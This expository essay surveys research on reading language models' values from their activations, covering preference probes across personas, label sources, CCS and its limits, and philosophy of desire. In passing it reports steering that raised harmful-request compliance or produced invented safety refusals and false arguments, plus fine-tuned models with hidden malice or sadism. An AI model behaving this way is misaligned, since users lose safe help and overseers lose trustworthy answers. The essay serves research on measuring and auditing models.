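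The result for the evil persona also seems to depend on details of the method. The earlier report found a correlation of −0.16 between the assistant's probe and the same character, there called "Sadist", compared with +0.243 in the later report. The earlier probe was trained on more tasks, with activations from a neighbouring token and layer. However, a probe trained on a different villain predicted the sadist's utilities with a correlation of 0.68. In both reports, training on several personas helped. With the total held at 2,000 tasks, the average correlation on new personas rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four.

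Gilg and colleagues also changed the persona more than a prompt does, by fine-tuning Qwen into a sadist on examples of sadistic responses and of harmful medical and financial advice. They then measured its utilities and activations under a matching persona prompt. A probe trained on the assistant failed almost completely on the sadist, correlating at −0.10 with its utilities, and a probe trained on the sadist correlated at +0.05 with the assistant's. Each probe worked well on the persona it was trained on (0.94 and 0.71), so both personas' preferences could be read from activations, but not with the other persona's probe.

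This matters because an undesirable character would more plausibly come from training than from a prompt that anybody can read. Some evidence is positive. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a probe trained on the ordinary assistant beat the baseline for each of eleven variants that other researchers had fine-tuned to have particular characters. One variant, which hides malice in helpful-looking advice, had utilities that correlated at −0.14 with the assistant's, but the probe's predictions correlated at 0.25 with the variant's utilities. However, these comparisons use the best layer for each variant, and picking that layer requires knowing the variant's utilities.

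The claims have become more modest accordingly. The abstract on the ICML page for *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes the representation as "largely shared across personas". In the latest version, Gilg and colleagues conclude that some preference information transfers across prompted personas, but that the picture isn't yet conclusive. The probe measures a preference in a context, which doesn't show that the model holds a value. The sadist example also shows how completely one round of fine-tuning can invalidate the probe's calibration.

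### One direction among several

The preference direction depends on the tasks used to find it. Gilg and colleagues left out each of the five task collections in turn and refitted the utilities and the probe. The new utilities correlated with the old at 0.93 or more, but the new directions had cosines of 0.705 to 0.959 with the original, or angles of about 45° to 17°.

Removing the general instructions changed the direction most, and removing the collection of harmful requests changed it least. If the direction mainly detected harmful requests, much as the Olmo readings mostly reflected refusal, leaving out most of those requests should have changed it considerably.

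Several quite different directions can also do the same job. After fitting a probe with direction $\hat w$ (scaled to length one), the researchers removed that direction from every activation,

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w,$$

and trained a new probe on what was left. The new direction is orthogonal to the old one by construction, yet it predicted the utilities of held-out tasks almost as well. So did later ones. On unseen topics, however, accuracy collapsed after the first removal, which suggests that the later probes rely on links between particular topics and preferences.

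The first direction is therefore special in one respect, but the second tracked the personas' utilities almost as well across a range of persona prompts, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58 for the first. The third did reasonably well for personas with positive interests but poorly (a correlation of about 0.16) for those whose instructions inverted the assistant's preferences.

Orthogonal directions can give similar readings because the entries of an activation tend to vary together. Suppose the two entries of a toy activation are always equal. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but they return the same reading for every input. In general, the correlation between the readings from directions $u$ and $v$ is

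$$\frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{(u^\top\Sigma\,u)(v^\top\Sigma\,v)}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. It equals the ordinary cosine only if the activations vary equally in all directions.

The same point applies to the probes for different personas, which have an average cosine of only 0.09 with one another. Gilg and colleagues are right that this doesn't prove that the personas use different features. But it does mean that the angle between two fitted preference directions is weak evidence of whether two personas, or two models, have similar preferences. Comparing the probes' readings on the same tasks is more informative. The vector itself still matters for steering, which adds it to the activations.

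### More than liking

Gilg and colleagues trained the probe only on choices between tasks, but it also separates true statements from false ones. True statements scored higher on average, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores are roughly normal, a random true statement outscores a random false one about 91% of the time in Gemma and about 82% in Qwen. Telling Gemma to play a compulsive liar reversed the difference, with true statements scoring 1.84 standard deviations lower than false ones.

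Preferring a task and judging a statement true are different, so the direction must represent something they share. Steering experiments give some clues about what that is. When the researchers added the direction to all tokens, Gemma's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%. When they subtracted it, the model refused some harmless requests and invented safety concerns. When they added it very strongly, the model sometimes declined work as beneath it, so the direction doesn't simply represent willingness to comply.

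In another experiment, the researchers steered only part of a long document. In one scenario, a finance chief wants an email written to tip off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Adding the direction over the incriminating passage made the model less likely to raise the ethical problem. Subtracting it over the corresponding passage in a harmless version made the model object in 49% of cases, compared with 2% when they steered a neutral passage elsewhere. The direction seems to act as a general mark of approval for whatever text it is applied to.

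What the model approves of also depends on its persona. Positive steering made open-ended answers more evil under the evil persona, but under the default assistant it left their rated evilness at the bottom of the scale. Gilg and colleagues can also steer the evil persona into choosing a *harmless* task by adding the direction to that task's tokens, which is good evidence against the idea that the direction merely strengthens obedience to the persona prompt. They concede that this doesn't exclude every explanation based on instruction-following or on making a task more salient.

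### The Valence-Assent Axis

A general approval signal would fit the findings of Lu, Song and Wang (2025) in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed 175 statements, such as the claim that abortion should be legal, and recorded the activation at the last token before each answer. They then computed the *first principal component*, the direction along which the activations vary most, rather than fitting a probe. At layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and the activations' positions along it correlated at 0.892 with the model's support for the statements.

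The researchers then derived two more axes from unrelated tasks. In one, the model judged whether words such as "gain" and "loss" were positive or negative, and readings on the resulting axis correlated at 0.964 with those on the original axis. In the other, the model judged alphabetical claims, such as that "a" comes before "b", and the correlation was 0.995. Lu and colleagues call the original axis the Valence-Assent Axis because it seems to represent both "what is good" and "what is true".

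Readings along two axes can correlate almost perfectly here even if the axes are far from parallel. The alphabetical claims are either true or false, so if the model judges them correctly, the readings should fall into two groups. Suppose each axis puts the true claims around +1 and the false ones around −1, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.07. The readings then correlate at $1/(1+0.07^2)$, or 0.995, because both axes separate the same two groups. Lu and colleagues say that the axes aren't identical.

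The steering results are more persuasive. Moving activations along the axis changed how the model rated the sentiment of news headlines. It also affected choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". In tasks with a correct answer, pushing the model towards a wrong answer often made it produce false but coherent arguments for that answer. For instance, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" by writing that "i" comes before "h". The effects on judgement and reasoning appeared in all eight models tested.

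In smaller models, the axis followed the model's own answers closely and the correct answers less closely, so it appears to represent what the model is about to endorse, whether or not that is correct. This would explain why a direction trained on task choices also separates true statements from false ones, since doing a task and affirming a statement both involve something like saying yes. But a readiness to say yes is not a value in the ordinary sense, because a model can affirm a statement, such as that "a" comes before "b", without valuing what it describes.

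### Confidence instead of caring

The word "value" is also confusing because it has a technical meaning in *reinforcement learning*, which trains systems by reward. There, the value of a situation is the reward the system can expect from that point on. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction representing this kind of value in the activations of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model.

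Jiang and colleagues used 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden requirement, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. In the first paragraph after the player works out the rule, they averaged the activations following the dash and subtracted the average of those before it, because the player's prospects should improve once the dash is in place. But the tokens after the dash also differ in position, and the researchers acknowledge that the resulting direction may include artifacts of how they constructed it.

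The direction nevertheless tracked confidence in different settings. After the model answered competition mathematics questions, the reading was higher when it judged its answer correct, whether it was asked if the answer was correct or if it was incorrect. The reading fell just before the model changed course with a word like "Wait". Steering upwards along the direction made such changes rarer and reduced the number of explanatory comments in the model's code, while steering downwards did the opposite.

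Jiang and colleagues suggest that the axis might measure a model's goals or preferences without relying on self-report. Some evidence supports this. They trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", when choosing from a list. Training raised the share of trials in which that word had the highest reading of all the options from 21% to 36.2%. The effect is clear, but the axis still failed to pick out the trained preference in almost two-thirds of trials.

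Readings on ordinary user prompts show that a model's confidence can differ greatly from what it cares about. The highest readings came from requests to extract facts from a passage in a fixed format, and some of the lowest came from questions about whether Taiwan is part of China. The high readings for extraction are better explained by the model being more likely to do it well than by the model caring deeply about it.

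Expected success could also explain part of what Gilg and colleagues found. Giving a harmful answer is a sign of failure for the default assistant but of success for the evil persona. Likewise, making a false statement is a sign of success when the model has been instructed to lie. We therefore can't tell from the reversals whether a direction represents what the current character wants or how well the character is doing.

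Steering the options provides a better test. When Gilg and colleagues added their direction to Gemma's activations over a task's description in the user's prompt, Gemma chose that task more often. Jiang and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B in the equivalent way with their axis, and it did not choose the option more often. They conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course rather than the appeal of an option. But Gilg and colleagues' direction also had little effect on a Qwen model, so the results may differ because of the models rather than the directions. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to extract both directions from Gemma and steer the same choices with each.

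## Where the labels come from and what could count as ground truth

Researchers call a direction in a model's activations a direction for security, preference or confidence because of the labels they used to find it. Gilg and colleagues took their labels from a model's choices between tasks, while Jiang and colleagues took theirs from a game in which a player gains or loses points. People can check a thermometer against melting ice and boiling water, but researchers have no model with a known amount of security to check a probe against. This is the *calibration problem*. The labels determine what a probe's reading means, so a systematic error in them becomes part of what the probe measures.

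### Four sources of labels

Labels can come from the model's statements, from its choices, from annotated texts, or from training that deliberately gives a model a value.

| Source of labels | Does it avoid asking the model about itself? | Are the labels independent of the model's outputs? | Typical systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's statements | No | No | Developers train models in how to describe themselves |
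| The model's choices | Yes, if it acts on them | No | Choices depend on the format and the persona |
| Annotated texts | Yes | Yes, if the model didn't write them | Annotators judge what a text expresses, not what the model favours |
| A trained-in value | Yes | Yes | Training may produce something other than the intended value |

None of these is fully independent of human interpretation, because someone always has to write the questions, pick the options, define the categories or choose the training data.

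Random mistakes in the labels do little harm. Suppose the texts that express a value have an average activation of $\mu_+$, the other texts have an average of $\mu_-$, and annotators put a random fraction $e$ of each group into the wrong one. With equal-sized groups, the difference of averages becomes

$$[(1-e)\mu_+ + e\mu_-] - [(1-e)\mu_- + e\mu_+] = (1-2e)(\mu_+-\mu_-).$$

If a random 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, the difference between the two groups' average activations shrinks by a fifth but keeps its direction. Systematic mistakes are worse because they can change the direction. If annotators mark every text about the police as a text about security, the direction tilts towards policing, and adding more texts labelled the same way doesn't correct it.

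High agreement between annotators doesn't rule out such mistakes. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise the evidence behind much research on deception and similar failures in AI. They examined a deception benchmark whose creators reported 97.1% agreement with human judges, and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to tell whether an answer was deceptive. They also scored one set of responses repeatedly with different language-model judges and cut-offs, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A probe trained on any one of these sets of labels would partly learn the scoring tendencies of the judge that produced it.

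### How much choices depend on the question

A model's choices depend heavily on how researchers elicit them, so they may not be a firmer basis for labels than its statements. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had five models assess pairs of cover letters, without asking the models about their own values. Each pair contained two versions of the same letter, rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism.

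The researchers varied whether the models compared the letters or rated each separately, whether they gave reasons first, and whether they played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Each change clearly shifted the preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions. A coach and a manager might reasonably prefer different letters, but it is harder to see why a settled preference for long-term thinking should depend on whether the model gives reasons first.

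Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues, whose fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on the country. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it again favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. A probe would therefore learn a ranking of countries from the four-point answers but not from the five-point answers, which are all the same.

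Khan and colleagues conclude that such outputs are largely a product of the format. That seems right, but the neutral answers aren't necessarily more accurate. Developers probably want a model to say that all lives count equally, so it may have been trained to describe itself as neutral, and the forced choice may reveal a bias that would matter if the model had to allocate scarce medicine. But forced choices can also exaggerate a bias. A model with a slight but consistent preference picks the same option almost every time, and Thurstone's formula turns that consistency into a large difference in utility.

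Even if the format stays fixed, choices don't always predict other choices. In an interim note on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Tim Hua and colleagues (2026) ranked 3,302 values in each of several models, using the same number of questions as the Olmo study. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which resembles Thurstone's but uses a different curve. Each value has a score $\theta$, and value $x$ beats value $y$ with probability

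$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_x-\theta_y)}}.$$

For example, Grok-4 scored 3.69 on "dramatic craft" and −3.41 on "narrative restraint". Unless a question's wording favours one of them, Grok-4 should choose dramatic craft about 99.9% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini's scores differ by only 1.73, which gives about 85%.

The researchers fitted the scores on 90% of the questions and tested them on the rest. The scores predicted 88.1% of Grok-4's choices and 85.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but only 62.4% of o4-mini's, compared with 50% for guessing. The ranking is therefore a poor source of labels for o4-mini. The model could still have values, because the list of values came from conversations with Claude, and o4-mini may weigh details of a question that these broad names miss.

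Hua and colleagues then had an automated auditor hold longer conversations with four of the models whose choices were easier to predict. For 20 pairs of values, the rankings predicted the models' behaviour better than chance, although the researchers had chosen the pairs for their large predicted differences. The rankings were worse at predicting refusals. When the researchers rewrote borderline harmful requests to appeal to values that a model ranked highly, the model generally refused just as often. The researchers suggest that current training can instil something like hard rules that override other values. If so, a probe calibrated on everyday choices might be poor at predicting behaviour in the situations that matter most for safety.

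### Searching for truth without labels

Every source of labels has its own errors, which makes it attractive to do without labels. The best-known attempt concerns knowledge rather than values. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents a method meant to find what a model knows even when it says something false. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

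CCS turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records an activation for each. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe, followed by a function that squeezes its output between 0 and 1, then gives the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true. Training looks for the probe that minimises the average of

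$$\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

Neither term of the loss uses human labels. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could bring it to zero by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises low confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. People hope that measurements of values will likewise stay accurate when a model's output becomes less accurate.

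But the CCS loss is the same whether a probe assigns a probability of 1 to a statement and 0 to its negation or the reverse, so training can produce a probe for truth or a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues used labels to decide between the two, choosing whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. They also describe a way to decide without labels, using the logic of statements joined by "and".

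### Why consistency isn't enough

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem goes much further than the choice of sign. Take any feature $h$ of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If a probe returns $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$, its loss is

$$(h-h)^2+\min(h,1-h)^2=0.$$

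This is the lowest possible loss, and it has nothing to do with truth. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that, with a slightly corrected version of the loss, one can turn any CCS probe into a probe for any other yes-or-no feature without increasing the loss. To do this, one replaces both probabilities with one minus their value on the questions where the probe and the feature disagree.

The proofs don't show that a linear probe could compute such features from real activations, or that training would find them, so both need to be tested experimentally. Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Label-free methods classified the reviews no better than chance. Two simpler methods had learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed", and so had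 many of the CCS probes, which differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting values.

In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice on whether the review was positive or negative. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In another version, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and the prompt didn't include her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes still predicted the answer Alice would give, though the simpler methods mostly predicted the correct answer.

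Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may not represent Alice's beliefs. For instance, when the prompt states her opinion, a probe might only detect whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears twice. Either way, the probes didn't measure what they were supposed to. The activations did contain the right information, because a probe trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, but the label-free methods found whatever stood out most.

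*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method by grouping similar activations and normalising each group, which should make distractions such as "Banana" stand out less. Beliefs like Alice's are a harder problem, because a model has to represent what many different people believe in order to predict text. Farquhar and colleagues expect these beliefs to pass any consistency test that knowledge passes.

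Consistency helps even less with values. The natural counterpart of CCS's rule is that a model can't prefer both A to B and B to A, and one could add that its preferences can't be circular. Every ranking meets both conditions, including alphabetical order, word count and the preferences of any character the model can imitate. Researchers can at least detect that a knowledge probe follows Alice by looking at questions she gets wrong, but they can't do this with values because no fact about the world makes her ranking of outcomes incorrect.

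### Harmful and safe statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) nevertheless adapted CCS to moral content in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They pair a safe statement with a harmful one, for example a claim that women lead effectively with a claim that they are too emotional to lead. They then add "Yes" or "No" to each statement, which gives four texts. A CCS probe returns the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the safe statement and $\bar p^+$ and $\bar p^-$ for the harmful one.

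The researchers compute two scores from these probabilities. The *contradiction index* is

$$p^+\bar p^+ + p^-\bar p^-,$$

which is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. *Polar consistency* is

$$\tfrac12\big[(p^+-\bar p^-)^2+(p^--\bar p^+)^2\big]\cdot s,$$

where $s$ is 1 if the probe favours the same statement with both endings and −1 if it doesn't. A model that accepts one statement as firmly as it rejects the other scores close to zero on both measures.

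Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers, compared with 1.6% of layers in smaller models. Instruction-tuned models generally did better than the others. As a control, the researchers replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This made both scores much worse in the larger models, and they take this as evidence that the scores reflect beliefs the models encode.

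The control shows that the probe depends on the negation. But without "not", the harmful and safe versions of a statement no longer have clearly opposite meanings, so any probe that responds to meaning should do worse, whether it measures belief, offensiveness or what most people would approve of.

The scores also don't show whether a model accepts safe statements or harmful ones. In an illustration by Sadiekh and colleagues, a model that firmly accepts safe statements has a polar consistency of 0.001 and a contradiction index of 0.17, while one that firmly accepts harmful statements has scores of 0.003 and 0.20. Only the separation accuracy distinguishes these cases, and it depends on the human labels "safe" and "harmful". The method can therefore show that a model represents the difference between harmful and safe claims, but not that it favours the safe ones.

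### Goals cannot be read from behaviour alone

If consistency can't identify a model's values, researchers have to rely on behaviour. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour would not determine its goals. The paper is about inferring human goals, but the argument applies to any agent.

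They describe an agent in two parts. The *reward function* $R$ gives every action in every situation a number for how much the agent wants to take it. The *planner* $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Together they produce the agent's *policy* $\pi$, which specifies what it does in every situation, so $p(R)=\pi$. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$, which proves the theorem.

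If a model can choose only between a safe plan and a risky plan, and always chooses the safe one, at least three descriptions fit its choices.

| Reward for safe plan | Reward for risky plan | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | picks the highest reward | safe |
| −1 | 0 | picks the lowest reward | safe |
| 0 | 0 | always picks the safe plan | safe |

A model that always chooses the safe plan may want that plan, may dislike it but always act against its own wishes, or may want nothing. Observing more of its choices can't show which description is correct, because all three predict the same choices.

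Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The odd descriptions need little more than the policy itself, so they are about as simple as any description can be. The sensible description is likely to be more complex, because it must specify the agent's particular biases. Reversing it takes only two minus signs, one in the planner and one in the reward function, so its opposite is about as simple. (The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely.) They conclude that inferring goals requires *normative assumptions*, which observation alone can't supply.

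Fitting utilities to a model's choices already requires an assumption, Thurstone's rule that the option with the higher utility draw wins. If every option instead had the utility $-\mu$ and the *lower* draw won, option $x$ would still beat option $y$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, so both versions fit every possible set of choices equally well. Almost everyone would accept the usual assumption, but every probe trained on such utilities relies on it.

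### What access to the network can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour, whereas researchers with a copy of a model can also see and change how it produces that behaviour. They can therefore rule out some of the descriptions that fit the behaviour. Suppose one program scores a safe plan and a risky plan and picks the one with the higher score, while another always returns "safe". Raising the risky plan's score far enough changes the first program's choice but has no effect on the second. The steering results on Gemma suggest that the model's choice, like the first program's, depends on something like a comparison of evaluations.

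The reversed description matters less once researchers can look inside the network. If they reverse the sign of an internal number and of every weight that uses it, the network computes exactly the same thing. A program that picks the higher of 1 and 0 makes the same choice as one that picks the lower of −1 and 0. Calling a number "value" when raising it makes an option more likely is therefore a harmless convention.

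Even with access to a model's activations, it is hard to decide which internal quantity is its goal. A model might choose the safe plan because it cares about safety, or because it expects the user to approve. Its activations could represent the plan's safety, the user's likely approval and an overall evaluation, and in ordinary cases all three would rise and fall together. Researchers can separate them by telling the model that the user enjoys risk and seeing whether its choice changes. But the result is still a choice in one context, and someone has to judge which contexts reveal what the model cares about. Access to the network therefore removes only part of the ambiguity, because researchers still have to decide how to label its parts. Gupta and colleagues also point to earlier findings that different internal mechanisms can produce identical behaviour, and that interpretability methods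 can yield spurious explanations even for random networks.

The labels could come from the network itself, without anyone having to choose them, if its geometry fixes the meaning of every activation. When a network's units output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it, the space of activations divides into regions, and within each region the rest of the network acts as a linear function. To find an activation's meaning, one would block all information from other tokens, pass the activation through the remaining layers, and see which token scores highest. An activation from the middle of processing "The capital of France is" might get the label "Paris".

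This procedure gives one repeatable answer without a separate training set, but that answer may not be what the activation means. Blocking the other tokens is a human choice that puts the network in a situation it almost never encounters. Most current models also use smooth units, which don't divide the space into exact linear regions. Even a perfect version would label activations with tokens rather than values. If an activation leads to the word "safe", the model may be recommending safety, describing it or mocking it.

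### What a model's value could be

The right standard for a value probe also depends on what a value is, and philosophers disagree about that.

If a value is an internal representation with the right causal role in producing action, it makes sense to look for it in the activations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine several theories of what makes an internal state represent something and argue that language models meet key conditions of each. They treat dispositions to act as a separate requirement for having beliefs and desires, and don't find the evidence that models have them decisive.

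The causal role matters because a model can represent an action as good without that representation leading it to act. The philosopher Patrick Butlin distinguishes *directive* representations, which instruct a system to act, from *descriptive* ones, which may represent an action as having a certain value. According to the abstracts of his work listed on PhilPeople, philosophers have paid little explicit attention to how to tell them apart. A probe that predicts a model's choices could be detecting either kind, and we couldn't tell which from its accuracy alone.

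Butlin's chapter "Desire in AI" considers arguments for and against attributing desires to AI systems. The desires that chatbots seem to express are weak evidence that they have any, since their self-reports match their behaviour poorly. A more interesting argument is that developers train many AI systems with reinforcement learning, which resembles the learning associated with desires in humans and animals. This is at least a reason to look for values in what that training changes. Butlin also suggests using AI systems to evaluate proposed conditions for desire. Those conditions are therefore still in dispute, so researchers can't simply calibrate their probes to a definition from philosophy.

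People who accept that AI systems can have desires may still expect to find them outside the activations. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that many theories allow language agents to have beliefs and desires, and that such an agent's "language of thought" is English. On this account, an agent's goals could be sentences in its memory file, which anyone can read without a probe. Butlin replies that such systems may not be agents, because they select their outputs by querying a language model.

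Others hold that goals are patterns in behaviour, a view most closely associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Saying that a chess program wants to capture the queen helps us predict its moves, while saying that a pocket calculator wants to get its sums right adds nothing to our predictions. On this view, fitted utilities are the model's values wherever they predict its choices well, and a probe is just a convenient way to estimate them. Grok-4 would then have clearer values than o4-mini, at least over the 3,302 values on the list.

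This view answers Armstrong and Mindermann by assuming from the start that the agent is broadly rational, which is a sensible normative assumption. Khan and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with it, because the best description of GPT-4o's behaviour seems to change when the questionnaire includes a neutral option.

A sceptic would say that current models don't have determinate values. *Desire homuncularism* argues that the goals of language models may be as "thin" as a thermostat's, and cites the philosopher Keith Frankish's description of such systems as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they may know a great deal but want nothing. In that case, a value probe could still predict what a model will do, but there would be no further fact about the model's values for it to detect. However, a model could have determinate values in some areas and not in others.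 For example, it could have a firm disposition to refuse requests for weapons but no settled preference between dramatic craft and narrative restraint.

### From belief to value

Philosophers have worked out more detailed standards for beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a representation can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Not all of them apply to values.

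Accuracy is the hardest standard to carry over from beliefs to values. To test a belief probe, researchers can use questions whose answers they know and the model almost certainly knows too, such as whether cats are mammals. They can't test a value probe this way because there is no standard list of values that every model surely holds. And if a probe indicates that a model doesn't value security, the probe isn't wrong just because the model ought to.

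The coherence test for beliefs can also be applied to preferences, but passing it is weak evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures in a network to satisfy the kind of coherence that current probes look for, and it is at least as likely that many would satisfy a similar test for preferences.

Uniformity means that the model represents beliefs the same way across subjects, so a probe trained on geography also works on medicine. This requirement is useful for values too. A direction for fairness that works for salaries but not for prison sentences is not a good candidate for a value the model holds.

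Use is probably the most important condition, but it has to be tested differently for values than for beliefs. A belief can serve any goal, while a value should favour different actions as the model's beliefs change. If a model chooses one of two plans because it values security, and then learns that the plan is dangerous, it should switch to the other plan, and its evaluation of the plans should change too. If it keeps the original plan, it may have been responding only to how that plan was described.

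*Do LLMs Have Desires?* tests whether a model's preferences work as incentives. The model is told to enter an essay competition in which a win will fund a particular cause, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The judges see only the essay. If the model's preferences between causes motivate it, it should write better essays when winning would fund a cause it ranks highly. This is a stricter test than asking the model which cause it prefers, because its answer might only describe the assistant's character, while extra effort on an unrelated topic is harder to explain that way.

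### Models trained to have a known value

Researchers come closest to having ground truth for values when they train a model to have a particular value and then check whether a measurement finds it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) does something similar for knowledge, using models trained to make systematic errors when a certain name appears in the prompt. Because the researchers chose the errors, they know when the model's output should differ from the truth.

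Jiang and colleagues' "grapefruit" experiment and Gilg and colleagues' sadistic fine-tune applied this kind of test to preferences, and both showed how much a measurement can miss. Audits use the same approach when one team trains a hidden goal into a model and another tries to find it.

A good test should also include things the measurement ought to ignore. Farquhar and colleagues used the words "Banana" and "Shed" for this purpose when testing probes for knowledge. For values, researchers could train one copy of a model to favour security and another only to write about security neutrally. If a probe gives the same high reading on both, it is detecting the topic rather than the value.

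Even here, the training target is imperfect ground truth, because fine-tuning can change more than researchers intend. Gupta and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two innocuous datasets, one about unpopular aesthetic preferences and the other about toilet-related themes. An automated judge then rated 5.88% and 4.52% of the resulting models' coherent answers as misaligned. A probe that responds to a model trained to be reckless may be responding to such side effects, so researchers need comparison copies of the model with the same amount of training on unrelated material.

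Training can also fail to produce the intended value. A model trained to choose safe plans might instead learn to prefer plans with long descriptions, if the safe plans in its training data had longer descriptions than the unsafe ones. Researchers have to test its choices in new situations to find out which preference it learned, so they again face the difficulties of using choices as labels. But those difficulties are easier to manage here, because researchers can look for one specific value and make it strong enough to show in any format.

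When a method is tested on models with a deliberately planted value, failure is stronger evidence about how it would perform on ordinary models than success is. A method that can't find a strong preference planted by researchers is unlikely to find a weaker one that nobody has described. But a method that succeeds may rely on features of the test that ordinary models lack. A planted value tends to be recent, narrow and unusually strong, while an ordinary model's values, if it has any, come from several stages of training and overlap with everything else it has learned. Researchers can also compare the test model with its version from before the value was planted, but an ordinary model has no otherwise identical copy without its values.

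Researchers could narrow this gap by planting values at several strengths, both early and late in training, and mixing the examples with ordinary data. If the readings rose with the model's choices in all these cases and stayed flat in the comparison copies, a high reading on an unfamiliar model would be much better evidence. Researchers would still have to assume that values that weren't deliberately planted look similar in the activations to planted ones.

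## Whether repeated measurements agree, and whether the direction is unique

Even with good labels, a reading is of little use if other people can't check it. To test *numerical* repeatability, they can run the same probe on the same weights and text and see whether they get the same number. To test *analytical* repeatability, they can measure the same value with their own prompts, layer, token position and training data and see whether they reach the same conclusion. A measurement can pass the first test and still fail the second.

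### Rounding and batch size

Computers store most numbers only approximately, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Language models usually run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds back to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total.

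Each entry of an activation is a sum of many products, which a graphics processor (GPU) splits into pieces. The split can depend on the *batch size*, the number of requests the GPU processes together. On a public service, the batch size depends on how many other people are using it. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this variation in batch size as the main reason models give different answers to the same prompt even without random sampling. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different completions. Chugh adds in *Batch-Invariant Kernels* that all 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued one way and 8 another.

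The remedy is *batch-invariant* computation, which adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 completions were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. In one test, 50 trials of the same prompt produced up to 18 different outputs under ordinary settings, but always one under the deterministic setting. The deterministic setting slowed the program by 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version. At release, it didn't support mixture-of-experts models and guaranteed identical results only on one or two GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses the remaining problem, which is that results can change with the number of GPUs that share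 a model.

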